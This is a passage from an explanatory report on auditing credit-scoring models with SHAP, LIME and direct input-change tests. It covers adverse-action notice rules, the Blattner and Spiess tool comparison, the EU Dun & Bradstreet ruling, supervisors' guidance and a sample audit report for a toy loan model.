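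*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more favourable to Shapley values. It shows that, with a fixed reference input, they satisfy several properties that financial experts would expect of an explanation of a language model. It recommends them for managing model risk, but names the amount of computation they require as a notable limitation. These properties make scores easier to compare, but they don't replace editing the text and checking how the output changes.

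### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model. The loan model supports their case, because anyone who can see its formula can read off the effects of 0.2 and 0.4 without using LIME or SHAP or querying the model.

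The usual reply is that many models are already in use, and the people who need to check them can't replace them or inspect their internals. Mihaila and colleagues point out that even gradient methods don't work on proprietary models, because these methods need access to the internals. For tasks such as answering questions in ordinary language, nobody has a short formula that could replace the model.

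A formula can also be too long to read. The Boston regression has only 13 features, but it has 78 interaction terms, one for each pair. Even a readable formula that contains postcode doesn't show how far postcode stands in for race. Rudin's argument is strongest for a lender that is building a new model from a modest table of data. It doesn't help an outside auditor who has to judge the model the lender already uses.

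### A procedure for one named variable

1. Write down the standard before computing any scores, including the size of effect that would break it.
2. Compute SHAP and LIME scores for a random sample and for any small group of particular concern, using several seeds. Use high scores to choose cases for testing, but don't clear the variable because of low ones.
3. Change only the named variable in the chosen cases and in about 300 random ones, and record how far the output moves. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including someone from any group that makes up 1% of applicants.
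4. If the standard compares the variable with another feature, change that feature in the same cases.
5. Report results separately for edited cases that no real applicant could resemble.
6. Compare the changes in output with the standard. If they contradict the attributions, base the verdict on the changes.
7. If the concern extends to proxies, change the suspected proxies together and compare the model's results between groups.

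## What weight do these scores carry in lending and other regulated decisions?

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must tell them why, and several companies that supply explanation software use SHAP to find the reasons. Because this duty applies to each decision separately, a lender can give every refused applicant accurate reasons and still use a model that relies too much on ZIP code.

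### The reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act both require lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to be specific. Under the rule, as quoted in the forum thread *Reg B adverse action*, a lender cannot simply cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

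The CFPB's 2026 rule left this duty in place, though it removed the effects test and amended the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes. A copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked on 24 August 2026, after the amendments took effect, still contains the sample forms for refusals.

The law doesn't prescribe how lenders find the reasons they give applicants. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the nonprofit FinRegLab, describes two steps. The lender finds the features that most worsened the applicant's score, then translates them into standard phrases such as "Length of employment". Official guidance discourages giving more than four reasons. The guidance lets the lender compare the applicant with people at or just above the pass mark, compare them with the average applicant, or use another method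 that gives similar results.

For a lender that uses SHAP, this is a choice of background data, and it can change the reason. Suppose the lender in the running example approves scores of 0.5 or more. It refuses an applicant with a low income, a good payment history and an unfavourable postcode, who scores 0.3. Her SHAP values are:

| Comparison group | Income | Payment history | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
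| All applicants | −0.175 | 0.100 | −0.125 |
| Applicants exactly at the pass mark | 0 | 0 | −0.200 |

Her main reason is low income in the first row, while postcode is the only reason in the second. The applicants at the pass mark also have a low income and a good payment history, so she differs from them only in postcode. Two lenders with the same model and pass mark could therefore give her different reasons, both correctly calculated.

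### Why a refusal notice can't settle an audit

A refusal notice lists the factors that counted against an applicant. Another applicant has a low income, a poor payment history and a favourable postcode, and she also scores 0.3. Compared with all applicants, her SHAP values are −0.225 for income, −0.100 for payment history and 0.125 for postcode. The lender would give income and payment history as reasons and leave out postcode, because it helped her. The model still relies on postcode, since she would have scored only 0.1 without a favourable one.

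A feature can also be missing from a notice because it ranked fifth, or because the lender uses one standard phrase for dozens of features. Approved applicants don't get refusal notices, so a collection of notices shows little about how the model treats them. The lender may also have refused someone under a separate rule, such as a ban on lending to people with a recorded bankruptcy, which no explanation of the model would show.

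If a notice lists postcode, that is some evidence that the model uses postcode, but not proof that it uses race. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, the notice must include a specific feature that the lender considered but doesn't have to explain how or why that feature counted. Checking whether postcode stands in for race still requires a comparison between groups.

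### How well the tools identified reasons for refusal

Blattner and Spiess tested explanation tools from seven companies alongside open-source versions of LIME, SHAP and permutation importance. They trained a logistic regression, a small neural network, an XGBoost model and a large neural network on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The XGBoost model and the large neural network, which they call complex, used hundreds of features.

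For the test on refusals, each tool had to name four features that drove the decision for each of 3,000 applicants. The researchers treated a predicted default risk above 10% as a refusal. They had no list of correct answers, so they compared the tools with randomly chosen features in two ways:

- **Similar applicants:** They looked for other people with nearly the same values for the four features. If these features explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of those people too.
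- **Changed features:** They changed the four features in the applicant's favour where possible and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

The average results were:

| Model and tool | Similar applicants accepted | Change in predicted risk | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP ranked by signed value | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
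| Complex models, random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP ranked by signed value | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random features | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

SHAP did much better than LIME on the complex models, where LIME was only slightly better than random features. But on the logistic regression, changing the features identified with LIME reduced the predicted risk more than changing those identified with SHAP. The researchers suggest that LIME's straight-line approximation suits a simple model better.

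How a tool ranked its scores also mattered. The best SHAP tools chose the features that raised the predicted risk most, while others chose the largest scores regardless of sign. With one of the tools that ignored the sign, the model accepted 24% of the similar applicants, compared with 6% for the worst tool that used it. In the loan model, an applicant with a high income, a poor payment history and an unfavourable postcode scores 0.4, and her SHAP values are 0.175, −0.100 and −0.175. Ranking them by absolute value would tie her high income with her postcode as the top reason for refusing her, even though her income raised her score. Absolute values are useful for measuring reliance over a whole dataset, but they can produce absurd reasons for a refusal.

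Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, which may explain part of LIME's poor result. This can't explain all of the result, because even the best LIME tool had 20% of similar applicants accepted.

The tools often selected different features for the same person. On the complex models, the selections from two SHAP tools that used the sign overlapped on an average of 1.8 of the four features, and those from two LIME tools on only 0.3. Blattner and Spiess write that much of the disagreement among the better tools disappears once related features are grouped, which is a generous reading of their figures. When they sorted the features into 14 types, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the SHAP tools' selections still overlapped on only 2.3 of four. The overlap rose to 3.1 with four broad loan-product categories, but with so few categories some overlap is almost inevitable.

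The reasons also depended on the model. For the same applicants, SHAP's top four features for XGBoost and for the large neural network overlapped by 30%. Reasons can change even when a lender retrains the same type of model with a new random seed.

The study is strong evidence that the choice of tool matters, but it does not give a general error rate for SHAP or LIME. The models had not gone through the revisions a lender would normally make. The data supplier also hid some feature names, so the researchers could not test how features are turned into the phrases applicants read.

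### What causes the gap between groups?

In a second test, each tool identified ten features that contributed to differences between minority and other applicants. The models did not use race or ethnicity, and the records did not include them, so the researchers estimated each person's minority status.

They measured the difference with the adverse impact ratio, which is the minority group's acceptance rate divided by the majority's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and lenders often use 0.8 as a benchmark. In the loan model with a pass mark of 0.5, the ratio for unfavourable and favourable postcodes would be 0.25/0.75, or 0.33.

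The main test reweighted the data so that a named feature had the same distribution in both groups:

| Type of tool | Average rise in ratio, one feature | Tests in which the tool beat random features | Average rise, top three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP combined with group differences | 0.17 | 98% | 0.28 |
| LIME or permutation importance combined with group differences | 0.17 | 88% | 0.30 |
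| No importance scores | 0.06 | 19% | 0.18 |

These averages don't separate LIME from permutation importance, but the two together did about as well as SHAP. Combining importance to the model with differences between the groups mattered most.

The test does not show that the model relies on the named features themselves. Giving both groups the same distribution of bankruptcies, for example, also makes their histories of missed payments more alike. A feature that the model ignores could pass the test if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

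Changing only the named features gave a much less favourable result. The average ratio rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for the logistic regression but fell from 0.63 to 0.51 for XGBoost, where only 4% of the tools' answers improved it. An auditor who reports the "drivers" of a group difference should therefore say whether correlated features were also allowed to change.

Removing the named features and retraining the model hardly reduced the differences between groups, and often made predictions much less accurate. Automated searches that considered accuracy and group differences together found better alternatives. These results are another reason not to use a list of high-scoring features as a plan for fixing the model, which is what LimeOut and FixOut do.

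The CFPB has dropped the effects test, but KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* (2026) reports that the Fair Housing Act and state disparate impact laws (liability for unequal results) remain unchanged. A mortgage lender, for example, may still need to investigate differences between groups.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

EU data protection law gives people a broader right to an explanation. The main judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by suggesting she was a good credit risk.

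The court held that she could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

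This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 judgment, a separate company's credit score counts as such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judgment does not mention LIME or SHAP, so any conclusion about them is an inference. The court said that the Austrian judge could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the first refused loan applicant, the lender could say that a favourable postcode would have raised her score from 0.3 to 0.5, enough for approval. She couldn't work that out from her SHAP value of −0.125 for postcode. A direct test is therefore closer to the court's example than a SHAP chart. A list of the top four features may also fall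 short if it leaves out other personal data the model used.

The judgment in C-203/22 interprets data protection law and does not decide what the EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires. Blattner and Spiess note that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act treated credit scoring as high-risk. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) compares the Act with principles in Singapore that call for ways to ask about, appeal against and request a review of AI-driven decisions.

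One proposal that goes beyond all of these duties is that a refusal should come with a realistic route to approval. Blattner and Spiess asked companies to find changes that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year, which they say is more than US law requires. For an XGBoost model, the companies proposed an average of 62 changes per person, and the model accepted only 36% of the applicants after those changes. So an applicant may get accurate reasons for a refusal and still not know how to get approved.

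### What financial supervisors say

*Managing explanations* comes from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, but does not represent the bank's official views. It warns that explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP can describe the model inaccurately, change sharply when the data changes slightly, or fail to hold for a wider population. Misleading explanations can look plausible, and there is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct.

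Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for complex models. They also propose frequent stability tests for models that don't meet the usual explainability standard. Using both LIME and SHAP would formally satisfy the first suggestion, but a direct test would add more independent evidence.

The paper also summarises 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. One option is to allow complex systems only alongside tools such as LIME or Shapley values, while recognising the tools' limits. Another is to use simpler models if the risks are high or the tools are inadequate.

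In one of the association's examples, a customer learns that driving history had a "40% impact" on her premium. SHAP values don't justify this wording, because the percentage would change with the background data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that telling ordinary customers what change would have led to approval may serve them better.

### What an audit report should disclose

None of these laws or guidance documents sets out the contents of an audit for over-reliance. A report should at least let another auditor repeat the work and see what could have changed the result. For the loan model, it could contain the following:

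| Item | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version number and dates tested; repeated test applications got the same scores at the start and end |
| Standard | Postcode must affect the score less than payment history does |
| Output explained | Predicted probability of repayment, not log-odds or the final decision |
| Background data | All eight profiles, equally common; base value 0.5 |
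| Removal rule | Marginal |
| Settings | SHAP computed from all eight coalitions; LIME with 5,000 samples, kernel width 1.3 and no feature selection |
| Noise | None for exact SHAP; for LIME, the typical difference between runs with different seeds |
| Correlated features | None among the three inputs; no data on race, so the audit did not test whether postcode acts as a proxy for it |
| Scores | Mean absolute SHAP value of 0.15 for postcode and 0.10 for payment history |
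| Direct tests | Changing postcode moved the score by 0.2 or 0.4; changing payment history always moved it by 0.2 |
| Verdict | This version fails the standard; the result does not cover later versions |

If the lender objects to publishing some of these details, the auditor could give the full report to the regulator and a shorter one to the public. The shorter version should still include the standard, the direct tests and any checks the auditor could not carry out.
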